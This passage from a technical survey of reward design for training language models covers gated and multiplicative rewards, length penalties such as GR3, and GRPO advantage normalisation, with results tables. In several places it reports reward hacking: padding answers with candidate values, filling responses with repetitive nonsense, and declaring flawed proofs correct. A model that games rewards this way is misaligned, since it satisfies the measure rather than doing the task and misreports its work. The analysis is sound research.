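| −2 | does anything at all | 100% | Completion and changes fell to zero after 75 steps |
| −1 | submits | 47.6% | Faster improvement than with a value of 10 |
| 0 | submits changed code | 19.6% | The setting of the main experiment |
| 10 | fixes the bug | 0.2% | Slow improvement |

A useful gate has a condition that the model meets often enough to learn from but cannot meet by repeating a harmless command. A gate that is always open offers no protection against such exploits. If the gate almost never opens, the step rewards become irrelevant and the model has to learn from the outcome scores alone.

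A designer can estimate this before training by measuring how often the untrained model meets each condition. In a group of eight independent attempts, the chance that at least one passes is 83% for a condition met 19.6% of the time, but 1.6% for a condition met 0.2% of the time. A low pass rate matters less if the outcome reward gives different scores to different failures. Here the scores of −2, −1 and 0 did this, which probably explains why the model still improved with the strictest gate.

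The paper's formula contradicts its text on how to treat a reward equal to the gate value, and anyone reproducing the method has to resolve this. The formula sets lower-priority rewards to zero when the higher-priority reward is less than or equal to its gate value. A failing patch scores 0 and the gate value is 0, so under the formula only a patch that fixes the bug opens the gate. The third attempt in the earlier example would then earn 0, not 2.0. But the text counts a reward equal to the gate value as good enough, and describes a gate value of 0 as blocking only missing and empty patches.

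For the outcome reward, the text is probably more reliable than the formula. Under the formula, a gate value of 10 would block the step rewards even for a successful patch, which contradicts the described threshold test. But the format gate works only under the formula, because an invalid turn scores 0, which equals the gate value, and the rule in the text would let it through. Setting each gate value between the possible scores, such as −0.5 for the outcome and 0.05 for the format, avoids the problem.

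Changing the condition as training proceeds also avoids a single compromise value. *RODS* (2026), a method for agents that use tools over several turns, rewards only valid formatting and tool calls in its first stage. In the two later stages, it rewards the share of turns that the agent resolves. The first stage includes a gate that should give zero to an attempt with no tool calls. As printed, the gate counts only failed calls, so an attempt with only successful calls would also get zero. This is presumably a notation error, but it is a good reason to test every gate on a flawless attempt before training.

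### Bonuses for intermediate answers

Xie, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Interleaved Reasoning for Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning*, combined three conditions, one of which depends on the progress of training. They taught models to alternate between thinking and answering, so that a user sees partial results early. In the pen problem the model would state 84, 69 and 23 as it reached them, then 18. Each correct intermediate answer can earn a bonus, but only if all of these conditions hold:

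- The final answer is correct.
- The format is valid, with thinking and answers alternating inside the right tags.
- Accuracy on the current training batch, $\text{Acc}(B)$, satisfies $\text{Acc}(B) > \text{Acc}(B-1) - 0.05$.

The paper describes the last condition as a requirement to improve on the previous batch, but the formula also accepts a fall of less than five percentage points. The condition is meant to withdraw the bonus when the model starts getting worse at the main task. The test is noisy because the batch size was only 16 and accuracy depends partly on which problems a batch contains.

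The bonus itself is at most 0.5. A correct final answer earns 2.0 and a wrong one −1.5, before scaling. Xie and colleagues compared three ways of sharing out the bonus when some intermediate answers are missing or wrong:

- All-or-none pays 0.5 if every intermediate answer is correct and nothing otherwise.
- Partial credit pays an equal share of the 0.5 for each correct one.
- Time-discounted credit pays 0.5 if all are correct. Otherwise it divides the share for each correct answer by its position, so early answers count for more.

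For the pen problem, with the right final answer, the rules give these bonuses:

| Correct intermediate answers | All-or-none | Partial | Time-discounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84, 69 and 23 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 84 and 69 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 84 only | 0 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 23 only, in third place | 0 | 0.17 | 0.06 |

The model has 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on logic puzzles about knights who tell the truth and knaves who lie, and on questions that require facts from several documents. The last column is the average over five benchmarks, three of which cover subjects the model had not trained on. All figures are percentages.

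| Intermediate reward | Knights and knaves | GPQA (graduate-level science) | MATH, hardest level | Average of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.7 | 30.8 | 28.8 | 41.6 |
| Without conditions | 31.3 | 30.3 | 29.3 | 39.2 |
| With conditions, partial | 49.8 | 46.5 | 29.8 | 47.8 |
| With conditions, all-or-none | 51.3 | 47.5 | 30.8 | 48.9 |
| With conditions, time-discounted | 53.3 | 48.9 | 31.3 | 50.1 |

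The conditions mattered much more than the rule for dividing the bonus. The bonus lowered average accuracy by 2.4 points without the conditions, but raised it by 6.2 points with them, even under the weakest rule. The three rules ranked in the same order on all five benchmarks, but only 2.3 points separate the best average from the worst. On MATH, the full gain from 28.8% to 31.3% is about five problems out of 198.

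Xie and colleagues reported the checkpoint with the highest test score, which somewhat inflates the figures. They also applied all three conditions together, so the comparison does not show whether the batch condition adds anything to a simple gate on a correct, well-formatted answer. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the time-discounted bonus raised the average by a smaller amount, from 70.4% to 74.3%.

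The bonus raised average accuracy on four benchmarks by 10.3 points when the model gave intermediate answers as it reasoned, but by only 1.4 points when it gave them all after finishing its reasoning. Intermediate answers probably help most when the model can still build on them.

Each intermediate answer needs its own strict check. In early experiments, Xie and colleagues accepted any intermediate answer that contained the right value. The models quickly learned to write long lists of candidate values, one of which was likely to match, so the researchers began requiring an exact match.

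### Format as a condition

Format is usually the easiest signal for a model to learn, which makes it a poor reward on its own. In a small open experiment, a 0.5-billion-parameter model trained on 100 grade-school problems and was rewarded only for putting an answer in the requested tags. Over 100 steps, the share of responses in the right format rose from 0.438 to 1.000, while accuracy fell from 0.228 to 0.025. Accuracy had already dropped to 0.060 by step 20.

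Rewarding only accuracy raised accuracy from 0.258 to 0.335 but lowered correct formatting from 0.390 to 0.062. A weighted sum, with 0.7 for accuracy and 0.3 for format, raised accuracy to 0.325 and correct formatting to 0.838. Each condition ran only once, with 50 problems in the evaluation set, so the small differences in accuracy mean little, but the collapse under the format-only reward is too large to dismiss as noise.

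A plain sum can therefore be enough for format if correctness has the larger weight. *TIER* (2026) reached a similar conclusion for tool use. Its reward adds scores for format, valid tool calls, successful execution and the final answer. When the answer had too little weight, models learned to satisfy the other three without solving the task, and training stalled before the answer reward took effect.

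A format gate removes that option, because good formatting alone earns nothing. *AdaReasoner* (2026), which trains models to use visual tools over several turns, multiplies everything else by the format score:

$$R = R_{\text{format}} \times (\lambda_{\text{tool}} R_{\text{tool}} + \lambda_{\text{acc}} R_{\text{acc}})$$

$R_{\text{format}}$ is itself a product over all turns, so one badly formatted turn makes the whole reward zero. If every turn is formatted correctly, good tool use can earn credit even when the final answer is wrong.

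Like a product of step scores, this gate becomes harsher as attempts get longer. A model that formats 95% of its turns correctly, with independent errors, passes in only 46% of 15-turn attempts. A designer can reduce these failures by first teaching the format through imitation and then adding the gate.

A reward function can apply a strict test without letting it cancel other rewards. Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When to Memorize and When to Stop*, trained a model that reads long documents in pieces and keeps notes. Its format reward is 1 only if every turn is valid, because a parsing error on one turn may cause the format errors on later turns, and the designers could not tell which turn caused the failure. They added this reward to the others, so a single bad tag lowers the total by one point and leaves the reward for a correct answer intact.

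### A reward for admitting errors

DeepSeekMath-V2, a model that DeepSeek trained to write mathematical proofs, also has a format gate, but the reward inside it is a sum. As Shao, Luo and colleagues explain in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), the model writes a proof followed by an assessment of its own work, which ends in a score. The reward is

$$R = R_{\text{format}} \times (0.76\, R_Y + 0.24\, R_Z)$$

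$R_Y$ is the quality of the proof according to a trained verifier: 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or gaps, and 0 if it has a fatal flaw. $R_Z$ measures the quality of the self-assessment and is a product:

$$R_Z = (1 - |s' - s|) \times R_{\text{meta}}$$

$s'$ is the score the model gave itself, and $s$ is the verifier's score. $R_{\text{meta}}$ measures whether the problems described in the self-assessment exist and justify the score. Without this factor, a model could earn full credit for a correct low score while inventing the errors it cites to justify that score.

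If the format is valid and $R_{\text{meta}}$ is 1, the rewards are:

| Proof | Model's score for itself | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1 | 1.00 |
| Complete | 0 | 0.76 |
| Minor errors | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Minor errors | 1 | 0.50 |
| Fatal flaw | 0 | 0.24 |
| Fatal flaw | 1 | 0 |

A model that admits a fatal flaw in its proof earns 0.24, while one that claims the same proof is correct earns nothing. A gate on proof quality would give both attempts zero. The designers wanted to score them differently because the model uses its self-assessment to revise its proofs. Before this training, it tended to declare its own proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws.

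The weights also make better proofs score higher than worse ones, because moving up one level of proof quality adds 0.38 to the reward, while the self-assessment adds at most 0.24. With these three levels, the order would hold for any self-assessment weight below one third.

The verifier's own training did use a pure product of format, score accuracy, and $R_{\text{meta}}$. Adding $R_{\text{meta}}$ raised the average quality of the verifier's analyses from 0.85 to 0.96 without making its scores less accurate. Some gain was expected, because the model that judged this improvement had also supplied $R_{\text{meta}}$.

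The finished system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates. In both cases it generated, checked and revised proofs over many rounds. The results show that this kind of reward can work in a far larger model than most published tests have used, but Shao and colleagues did not compare it with other formulas.

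### Gating on evidence instead of success

A gate can also depend on whether there is enough evidence to score a step. *Gated-BEPO* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to agents that shop on WebShop, a simulated website, or carry out household tasks in a text environment. Eight attempts at the same task often pass through the same page. If some attempts click on one product from that page and others on another, comparing their later results indicates which click was better. No such comparison is possible when every attempt takes the same path from the page.

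The method combines all eight attempts into a graph in which identical observations become a single state. The value $V(s)$ of a state is the average, over every recorded move out of it, of the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. A move from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$ then gets the score

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

which is positive if the move was better than the average move from that state. A step's credit, $A_{\text{step}}$, also includes part of the scores of later moves. The final advantage is

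$$A = \eta\, A_{\text{outcome}} + 1.5\, \rho\, A_{\text{step}}$$

The gate $\rho$ is 1 if the attempts moved from this state to at least two different next states, and 0 otherwise. When $\rho = 0$, $\eta$ is 1 and the step gets only the ordinary outcome advantage. When $\rho = 1$, $\eta$ is smaller so that the outcome advantage does not overwhelm the step credit.

The gate does not depend on success, so a good click in a failed attempt can still earn positive step credit. But the credit ultimately comes from outcomes. In WebShop, only a fully correct purchase earns a reward, so if all eight attempts fail, every value is zero and there is no credit to distribute.

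On WebShop, a 1.5-billion-parameter model succeeded 62.5% of the time with outcome credit alone and 66.4% with step credit added everywhere. Restricting step credit to states that passed the gate raised success to 73.8%, and also lowering the outcome weight in those states raised it to 75.9%. The same gate and weighting raised the success rate of another method of estimating step credit from 64.5% to 70.1%.

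Yan and colleagues then varied the evidence required, with the lower outcome weight in place whenever the gate was open:

| Required before step credit counts | Success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 70.4% |
| Two visits to the state | 62.5% |
| Two different next states | 75.9% |
| Three visits and two different next states | 72.0% |
| Three different next states | 66.8% |

As with software repair, an intermediate setting worked best. Requiring more evidence discards useful comparisons, since eight attempts seldom take three different paths from the same state. The poor result for two visits is harder to explain. Yan and colleagues point out that repeated visits provide no comparison if they all lead to the same place, but the version that requires no evidence has the same problem and did better. These tests used a single training seed, so the exact ranking may not hold in other runs.

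## Multiplying the reward by a graded factor, as in length control

Most gates are binary, but a reward function can also multiply a correct answer's reward by a factor that varies continuously. Length is the best-studied case because longer reasoning takes more computation and an outcome reward doesn't discourage it. In one experiment from *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, ordinary GRPO training lengthened a 7-billion-parameter model's average response on MATH500 from 3,994 to 5,006 tokens, while accuracy stayed at 92.1%.

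### Why subtracting length can fail

The simplest remedy is to subtract a penalty for every token. The table compares a penalty of 0.1 per 1,000 tokens with the multiplicative factor explained below.

| Answer | Length in tokens | Reward with subtraction | Reward with multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 12,000 | 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 | 0.62 |
| Wrong | 1,000 | 0 − 0.1 = −0.1 | 0 |

With subtraction, the wrong answer gets 1 point less for correctness but is penalized 1.1 points less, so it scores higher than the correct one. The same reversal in ranking occurs in weighted sums, and a smaller penalty prevents it.

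A length penalty can reduce accuracy even when it never ranks a wrong answer above a right one. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with the reward $c - 0.3\,\ell/L$, where $\ell$ is the length of the reasoning and $L$ is its limit of 8,192 tokens. The penalty could not exceed 0.3, so every right answer outranked every wrong one. Accuracy on MATH-500 still fell from 88.8% to 68.0% over 1,200 steps, and the average response shrank from 5,553 tokens to 561.

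The likely cause is that the penalty ranks wrong answers by length. If two attempts both fail, one after 500 tokens and the other after 600, they earn −0.018 and −0.022. In a group of two, GRPO turns this difference into advantages of +1 and −1, so the model learns to fail in fewer tokens. Lee and colleagues claim that such advantages can grow without limit, but their calculation for two attempts gives exactly 1, and in a group of 16 no advantage can exceed about 3.9. Their result does show why shrinking the penalty may not help, since the normalisation cancels the penalty's size when every attempt fails.

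Adding a reward for length can fail in the same way. *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks* (2026) added a bonus that grew with length, to keep a model's reasoning from becoming too short. The model filled its responses with repetitive nonsense up to the maximum length, and its accuracy collapsed. The paper then restricted the bonus to correct answers and capped it at a target length.

### Earlier length rewards

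Kimi k1.5 adds a length term to the reward that compares each response with the shortest and longest in its group. Before weighting, a correct response gains up to 0.5 for being short and loses up to 0.5 for being long. A wrong response can't gain reward for being short but still loses reward if it is longer than the midpoint between those two lengths, so correctness gates only the bonus.

Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, multiplied the reward for a correct response by a factor that depends on its length. They measured how many standard deviations the length was above or below the average for correct responses, and used a sigmoid function to convert the result into a number between 0 and 1. A correct response loses a fraction of its reward that depends on this number, and a wrong one earns 0.

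Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to follow a length given in the prompt. One version, L1-Exact, subtracts a penalty from the reward when the output is longer or shorter than the target. L1-Max treats the target as an upper limit and instead multiplies the reward by a graded factor.

In the formulas below, $x$ is a response's position between the shortest (0) and the longest (1) in its group, $z$ is its distance from the average in standard deviations, $n$ is its length, and $n^*$ is the requested length. The constants $w$ and $\alpha$ differ between designs.

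| Design | Correct answer earns | Wrong answer earns | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi k1.5 | $1 + w(0.5 - x)$ | $w \min(0,\ 0.5 - x)$ | Adds, with a partial gate |
| Arora and Zanette | $1 - \alpha\,\sigma(z)$ | 0 | Multiplies |
| L1-Exact | $1 - \alpha \lvert n^* - n \rvert$ | $-\alpha \lvert n^* - n \rvert$ | Subtracts |
| L1-Max | $\alpha(n^* - n) + 0.5$, limited to between 0 and 1 | 0 | Multiplies |

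Subtracting a length penalty can work, as it did for L1-Exact. Its $\alpha$ was 0.0003, so a right answer had to miss the target by more than 3,333 tokens to rank below a wrong answer of the requested length. More importantly, a short response gains nothing unless the prompt asks for one. L1-Exact scored only about 1% below a comparable model trained without length targets, and L1-Max matched that model.

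Newer designs still use sums. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) adds $\ell/L$ to the reward when long responses are more accurate on the question and subtracts it when short ones are. The paper describes correctness as the main term, but when $\ell/L$ is subtracted, a correct answer of maximum length earns 0, about the same as a very short wrong one.

### Group Relative Reward Rescaling

*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* introduces Group Relative Reward Rescaling (GR3), which multiplies the task reward $R$ of attempt $i$ by a length factor:

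$$\hat{R}_i = R_i \times S_i, \quad \text{where} \quad S_i = \frac{1}{1 + \alpha\, \ell_i / \bar{\ell}}$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the attempt's length and $\bar{\ell}$ is the average length in its group. With $\alpha = 0.33$, the value used for mathematics and code, a correct answer of average length keeps 75% of its reward, one of half that length keeps 86%, and one of twice that length keeps 60%. The factor never reaches zero, so a correct answer always earns more than a wrong one.

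Comparing lengths within the group allows longer answers on hard problems, because attempts at those problems tend to be longer. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) instead adjusts for difficulty by weakening the length penalty on correct answers when few attempts at the problem succeed.

To see why multiplication removes the incentive to fail quickly, write $\mu$ for a group average and subtract the average reward from each attempt's reward, as GRPO does. If the designer adds a length term $\lambda S$, the result is

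$$(R - \mu_R) + \lambda (S - \mu_S)$$

With a product it is

$$R\,(S - \mu_S) + \mu_S\,(R - \mu_R) - \sigma_{RS}$$

where $\sigma_{RS}$, the covariance of $R$ and $S$, is the same for every attempt in the group. In the sum, the length difference always has weight $\lambda$. In the product its weight is $R$, so it disappears for an attempt that earns 0 and has its full effect on one that earns 1.

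#### Rewards between 0 and 1

GR3 differs from a gated length penalty only when the task reward is graded, as in chat training, where a reward model scores each response. A hard gate then needs a threshold score above which the length penalty applies. Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and two responses are twice the average length. With $\alpha = 0.33$, the penalty is 0.40. A response scored 0.81 drops to 0.41, while one scored 0.79 keeps its full reward. GR3 gives them 0.49 and 0.48, which preserves their order.

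The GR3 team tried several thresholds in chat training, and all of them gave lower task rewards than ordinary GRPO and shorter responses than the original model. A threshold could instead vary with the group. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) describes an NVIDIA design that gives extra reward for the shortest reasoning or the shortest final answer in a group, but only if the response's quality reaches the group's 80th percentile.

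Multiplying a graded reward by a length factor can still favor a shorter, worse response, although the GR3 paper says that multiplication eliminates the trade-off between quality and brevity. With $\alpha = 0.33$, a response scored 0.9 at twice the average length earns 0.54, while one scored 0.7 at half the average earns 0.60. The chat experiments avoided this problem with a much smaller $\alpha$, 0.00133. At that setting, the longer response needs a score only about 0.2% higher than the shorter one's to earn more, so length changes the ranking only when the scores are nearly equal.

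The task reward must also never be negative. Otherwise, the length factor would bring a negative reward closer to zero as the response got longer, and the model could reduce its penalty for failing by writing more. GR3 avoids this in chat training by converting the reward model's scores to values between 0 and 1.

### What "lossless" means

The GR3 team calls its method lossless because it aims to shorten responses without giving up the improvement that reinforcement learning brings. This is a weaker claim than the guarantee of potential-based shaping. It rests on a condition for choosing $\alpha$, that a response with the highest task reward in its group and average length should not get a negative advantage:

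$$\frac{R_{\max}}{1 + \alpha} \geq \mu_{\hat{R}}$$

During a short trial at the start of training, the team measured how often different values of $\alpha$ met this condition and chose the largest that met it consistently, for example in at least 99.9% of cases. Training does not enforce the condition afterwards.

The condition protects only a typical good answer. The table shows four attempts with $\alpha = 0.33$, first with the 3,000-token answer wrong and then with all four right:

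| Length in tokens | Length factor | Advantage if the 3,000-token answer is wrong | Advantage if all are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.90 | +0.91 | +1.21 |
| 2,000 | 0.82 | +0.68 | +0.47 |
| 3,000 | 0.75 | −1.65 | −0.15 |
| 6,000 | 0.60 | +0.06 | −1.52 |

When all four answers are correct, the longest one gets a strongly negative advantage. The answer of average length also gets a negative advantage, and this holds for any positive $\alpha$ unless all the lengths are equal. GR3 therefore excludes groups in which every attempt earns the maximum reward. If 15 of 16 attempts are correct, the group stays in training, and some correct answers can still get negative advantages.

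Other length rewards have the same problem. *DRPO* (2025) gives an example in which a length penalty changes a long correct answer's advantage from +1 to −0.17. *Think Twice* (2026) describes a gated reward that gives 1 to correct answers no longer than the median correct answer and 0.5 to longer correct ones. If half the correct answers fall on each side, the longer ones get negative advantages once more than two thirds of the attempts are right. *Think Twice* attributes a decline in performance to negative advantages for valid derivations of 1,200 to 3,000 tokens. The remedy removed the negative signal for long correct answers but still reinforced short correct ones and discouraged wrong ones.

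A gate can stop the model from being rewarded for short wrong answers and still leave training unstable. Lee and colleagues trained two runs that differed only in random seed, both with a brevity bonus of up to 0.3 for correct answers only. One ended at 84.4% accuracy on MATH-500 with 2,255 tokens per response, while the other collapsed to 59.6% with 591 tokens.

The reward formula alone does not explain that collapse, because at 59.6% accuracy the average reward on these problems can be at most 0.596 × 1.3 = 0.77, while the original model's 88.8% accuracy would earn about 0.89 even without a bonus. A more plausible cause is the comparison among correct answers, where a small difference in length can determine the whole advantage. Lee and colleagues' own method reduces the bonus when training accuracy falls, and it reached 88.4% accuracy with 2,134 tokens. They tested only one model size,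 and two runs are too few to estimate reliably how often a fixed bonus fails.

### How well GR3 works

In the paper's chat experiments, adding a length term to the reward quickly shortened responses and severely reduced task reward at every weight tried, while GR3 kept improving. The team also tried Kimi k1.5's reward, but training collapsed and the paper omits the results. The team attributes the collapse to the incomplete gate but did not test that explanation separately.

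For mathematics, the next table compares models trained from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B. LC-R1 gives a brevity bonus only to correct answers. *DLER* (2025) builds on truncation, which gives no reward to responses over a fixed length.

| Model | AIME 2025 accuracy | AIME 2025 tokens | MATH500 accuracy | MATH500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.4% | 14,032 | 92.1% | 3,994 |
| LC-R1 | 36.3% | 7,960 | 89.1% | 1,546 |
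| DLER | 35.6% | 3,288 | 93.2% | 1,650 |
| GRPO | 44.7% | 12,540 | 92.1% | 5,006 |
| GR3 | 46.9% | 8,582 | 94.0% | 1,764 |

GR3 was more accurate than GRPO and used 32% fewer tokens on AIME 2025 and 65% fewer on MATH500. This comparison is more reliable than those with LC-R1 and DLER, which are published models with their own training data and settings. "Lossless" is approximately right for code, where the 7-billion-parameter GR3 model scored 41.6% on LiveCodeBench against GRPO's 42.4% but used 7,504 tokens instead of 10,956.

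The results for chat were similar. On Arena-Hard-Auto, a chat benchmark, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 77.2 before training, 90.6 after training with GRPO and 92.8 after training with GR3. GRPO doubled the model's average response length from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens, while GR3 kept it at 1,178.

The team attributes the higher accuracy to shorter responses, which spread the reward over fewer irrelevant tokens. Accuracy may also have risen because fewer attempts hit the 16,384-token limit during training. The paper does not distinguish between these explanations.

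A comparison with Arora and Zanette's reward shows that the shape of the factor also matters. The GR3 team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 800 steps with each method:

| Method | AIME 2024 accuracy | AIME 2024 tokens | MATH500 accuracy | MATH500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 41.0% | 12,885 | 87.2% | 5,788 |
| Arora and Zanette, weight 0.01 | 41.4% | 9,544 | 76.0% | 1,349 |
| Arora and Zanette, weight 0.2 | 41.3% | 10,412 | 60.5% | 1,265 |
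| GR3 | 44.0% | 8,760 | 88.7% | 2,405 |

Both rewards multiply and ignore the length of wrong answers, so the gate can't explain the difference on MATH500. Arora and Zanette divide by the standard deviation of the lengths, which becomes very small when a model answers easy problems in almost the same number of tokens. If correct answers average 200 tokens with a standard deviation of 5, a correct answer ten tokens longer than average raises the sigmoid from 0.50 to 0.88, but lowers the GR3 factor only from 0.752 to 0.743.

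Arora and Zanette had much better results in their own experiments, which used only 100 training steps and a different way of computing advantages. Their 7-billion-parameter model used 30% fewer tokens on MATH with a 1% loss of accuracy, and about 50% fewer on GSM8K with similar accuracy. The later failure may therefore depend on longer training as well as the formula.

GR3's results also depend on its penalty weight, $\alpha$. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, raising $\alpha$ from 0.33 to 1.00 lowered AIME 2024 accuracy from 45.2% to 34.9%. Lowering $\alpha$ from 0.33 to 0.10 also reduced accuracy, to 43.2%, and made responses longer.

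### Using a process score as the factor

A designer can replace the length factor with a process score and keep the same protection for wrong answers. The designer can also adapt the condition for choosing $\alpha$ so that a correct answer with typical reasoning does not get a negative advantage. But excluding groups in which every answer is right makes less sense here, because those groups offer the clearest chance to teach the model to prefer well-reasoned correct answers over lucky ones.

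The larger difference is that a program can count tokens exactly, so a response can improve its length score only by being shorter. A process score is usually a model's estimate, which a response can raise by sounding more convincing. Even an exact token count is an imperfect measure of waste. In one published example, the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with Arora and Zanette's reward cut its working on a rotation problem to a single line, skipped necessary steps and got the wrong answer.

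Multiplication also carries the scorer's errors into the reward for every correct answer. If a scorer gives a process score of 0.5 to a correct solution that deserves 0.9, the pure product $cp$ is 0.4 too low. With a floor, as in $c(0.6 + 0.4p)$, the same scoring error makes the reward only 0.16 too low. If a reward multiplies two judged scores that are both 20% too high, the result is 44% too high.

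## What group-based training does with a gated reward

GRPO trains the model on each attempt's advantage. It calculates this by subtracting the group's mean reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. The advantage therefore depends on the other attempts in the group, and a difference that looks negligible in the reward formula can determine the whole update.

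### Advantages of the four attempts

The table applies GRPO's formula to the rewards of attempts A to D from the comparison of adding, gating and multiplying, treating the four attempts as one group.

| Reward | A (right, 0.9) | B (right, 0.4) | C (wrong, 0.9) | D (wrong, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only: $c$ | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Equal sum: $0.5c + 0.5p$ | +1.27 | +0.48 | −0.32 | −1.43 |
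| Gate with a floor: $c(0.6 + 0.4p)$ | +1.22 | +0.76 | −0.99 | −0.99 |
| Pure product: $cp$ | +1.55 | +0.20 | −0.88 | −0.88 |

Under the pure product, B's advantage is only a fifth of what it is under an outcome reward, although its answer is just as correct. If its process score falls from 0.4 to 0.2, its advantage becomes −0.20 and training makes this correct attempt less likely. This happens because B's reward, though still higher than C's and D's, is now below the group's average.

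*GDEPO* (2026) proves that a correct attempt can get a negative advantage whenever other rewards are combined with correctness. For a gate, simple arithmetic gives the exact condition. Suppose $k$ of the $G$ attempts are right, wrong ones earn 0, and right ones earn between $L$ and $H$. In the worst case, one right attempt earns $L$ and the others earn $H$. The first is then below the group's mean if

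$$\frac{k-1}{G-1} > \frac{L}{H}$$

With a pure product, $L$ is 0, so this can happen once two attempts are right. With a floor of 0.6, it takes at least six right attempts out of eight, or 11 out of 16. The floor therefore protects correct answers best on hard problems, where few attempts are right.

The designer may want a correct attempt to receive a negative advantage if its reasoning is poor and the group contains better solutions. The negative advantage is a problem when the process score is wrong.

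### When every attempt is right

Suppose all four attempts are correct, with process scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4. Under $c(0.6 + 0.4p)$ they earn 0.96, 0.96, 0.96 and 0.76, and the last one gets an advantage of −1.73. If its score were 0.89 instead of 0.4, its reward would be 0.956, but its advantage would still be −1.73.

When every attempt in a group is correct, normalization cancels the size of the gap between their rewards, just as it cancels the size of a length penalty when every attempt fails. It also cancels the designer's weights, because subtracting the mean removes the 0.6 and dividing by the standard deviation removes the 0.4. Raising the floor limits how much accuracy a model can trade for better-looking steps, but it has no effect in this group. If a judge scores one correct solution 0.01 below the others, training pushes the model away from that solution more strongly than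 it did from the wrong answers C and D in the mixed group.

Fan and colleagues present reward variation within groups of correct programs as a key advantage of ReCode. An outcome reward gives every program in such a group the same score, so the model learns nothing from it, whereas a gated reasoning score lets the model learn to prefer the better-reasoned programs. This is a benefit if the scorer can tell which programs are better reasoned. ReCode's scorer was 62.6% accurate on test pairs. At that accuracy, a group of two correct programs would produce a full-strength update in the right direction about five times in eight and in the wrong direction otherwise, which averages to about a quarter of full strength in the right direction.

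These errors partly cancel over many groups if they are random, but not if the scorer consistently prefers, say, a confident tone. The test pairs also contrasted sound with flawed reasoning, and two correct programs may be harder to rank. ReCode's good results suggest that enough of the signal was useful in that case, but Fan and colleagues did not measure the effect of all-correct groups separately.

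*Harnessing the Power of Reinforcement Learning for Language-Model-Based Information Retriever* (2025) shows the harm more directly, in a model trained to expand search queries and documents. Estimating each reward by sampling added noise with a variance of about 0.00001, which should have been negligible. But when all the attempts in a group deserved the same reward, GRPO scaled this noise up to a variance of 1, so the advantages were more or less random and training failed. Subtracting the group's mean without dividing by its standard deviation solved the problem.

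*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) also reports that removing the division improved performance when the rewards were graded and noisy, but had little effect when they were sparse and exact. A gated reward combines both kinds, since the verifier's part is usually close to exact and the process score often is not. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower bound on the noise in a normalised update. The bound is inversely proportional to the variance of the group's rewards, so halving their standard deviation quadruples it.

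### How often a group teaches nothing

With a yes-or-no reward, a group provides no signal when its attempts are all right or all wrong. If the model solves the problem with probability $q$ and the attempts are independent, the chance of this is

$$q^G + (1-q)^G$$

For groups of eight:

| Success rate $q$ | All wrong | All right | No signal from an outcome reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 66% | under 0.1% | 66% |
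| 20% | 17% | under 0.1% | 17% |
| 50% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| 80% | under 0.1% | 17% | 17% |
| 95% | under 0.1% | 66% | 66% |

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) applies this formula to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems that an 8-billion-parameter model had attempted 64 times each. With groups of eight, 44% of the problems would give no signal on a typical draw. Groups of 16 reduce this to 32%, and groups of 64 to 17%. Drawing groups of eight directly from the recorded attempts gave 43%, so assuming independence introduces little error here.

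Bay and Yearick call 11.2% of the problems silent at every group size because the model either never or always solved them. This figure is probably too high, because a problem with a true success rate of 1% has a 53% chance of showing no success in 64 attempts, and a large enough group would include a success.

Hard problems thus lose most of their chances to contribute to training before the reward formula matters. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) counted the training steps on which each problem contributed an update, again with groups of eight. The hardest problems contributed on an average of 2.14 steps per run, compared with 5.26 for easy ones. When they did contribute, GRPO's division scaled their rewards up about 17% more than those of easy problems, so too few usable groups, rather than weak updates, limited learning on them.

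With a gated reward, groups in which every attempt is correct give a training signal as long as their process scores differ. Groups in which every attempt fails still give none and need some form of partial credit. In all-correct groups, the signal comes entirely from the process scorer. At a success rate of 95%, two thirds of the groups are all correct. As training succeeds and more problems become easy, the process score determines a growing share of the updates, with no wrong answer in the group to compare against.

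A designer who doesn't trust the scorer to rank correct answers can discard groups in which every answer is correct. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, samples extra problems and keeps only groups that contain both right and wrong answers. With a gated reward, a filter on accuracy removes all-correct groups, while a filter that only requires the total rewards to differ keeps any all-correct group whose rewards vary.

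*Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) instead adds artificial attempts with a reward of 0 to an all-correct group. With eight correct attempts and one artificial failure, each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +0.33. More artificial failures would raise the advantage further, but according to the paper, larger advantages do not lead to better performance. The method reinforces correct answers without a judge, but it rewards a lucky guess as much as a full solution.

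### Dropping the division

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, proposed the simplest repair, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"). It keeps the subtraction and removes the division by the standard deviation:

$$A_i = r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)$$

In the all-correct group, the size of a process-score difference now matters again:

| Score of the last attempt | Floor | GRPO | Dr. GRPO |
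|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.6 | −1.73 | −0.150 |
| 0.89 | 0.6 | −1.73 | −0.003 |
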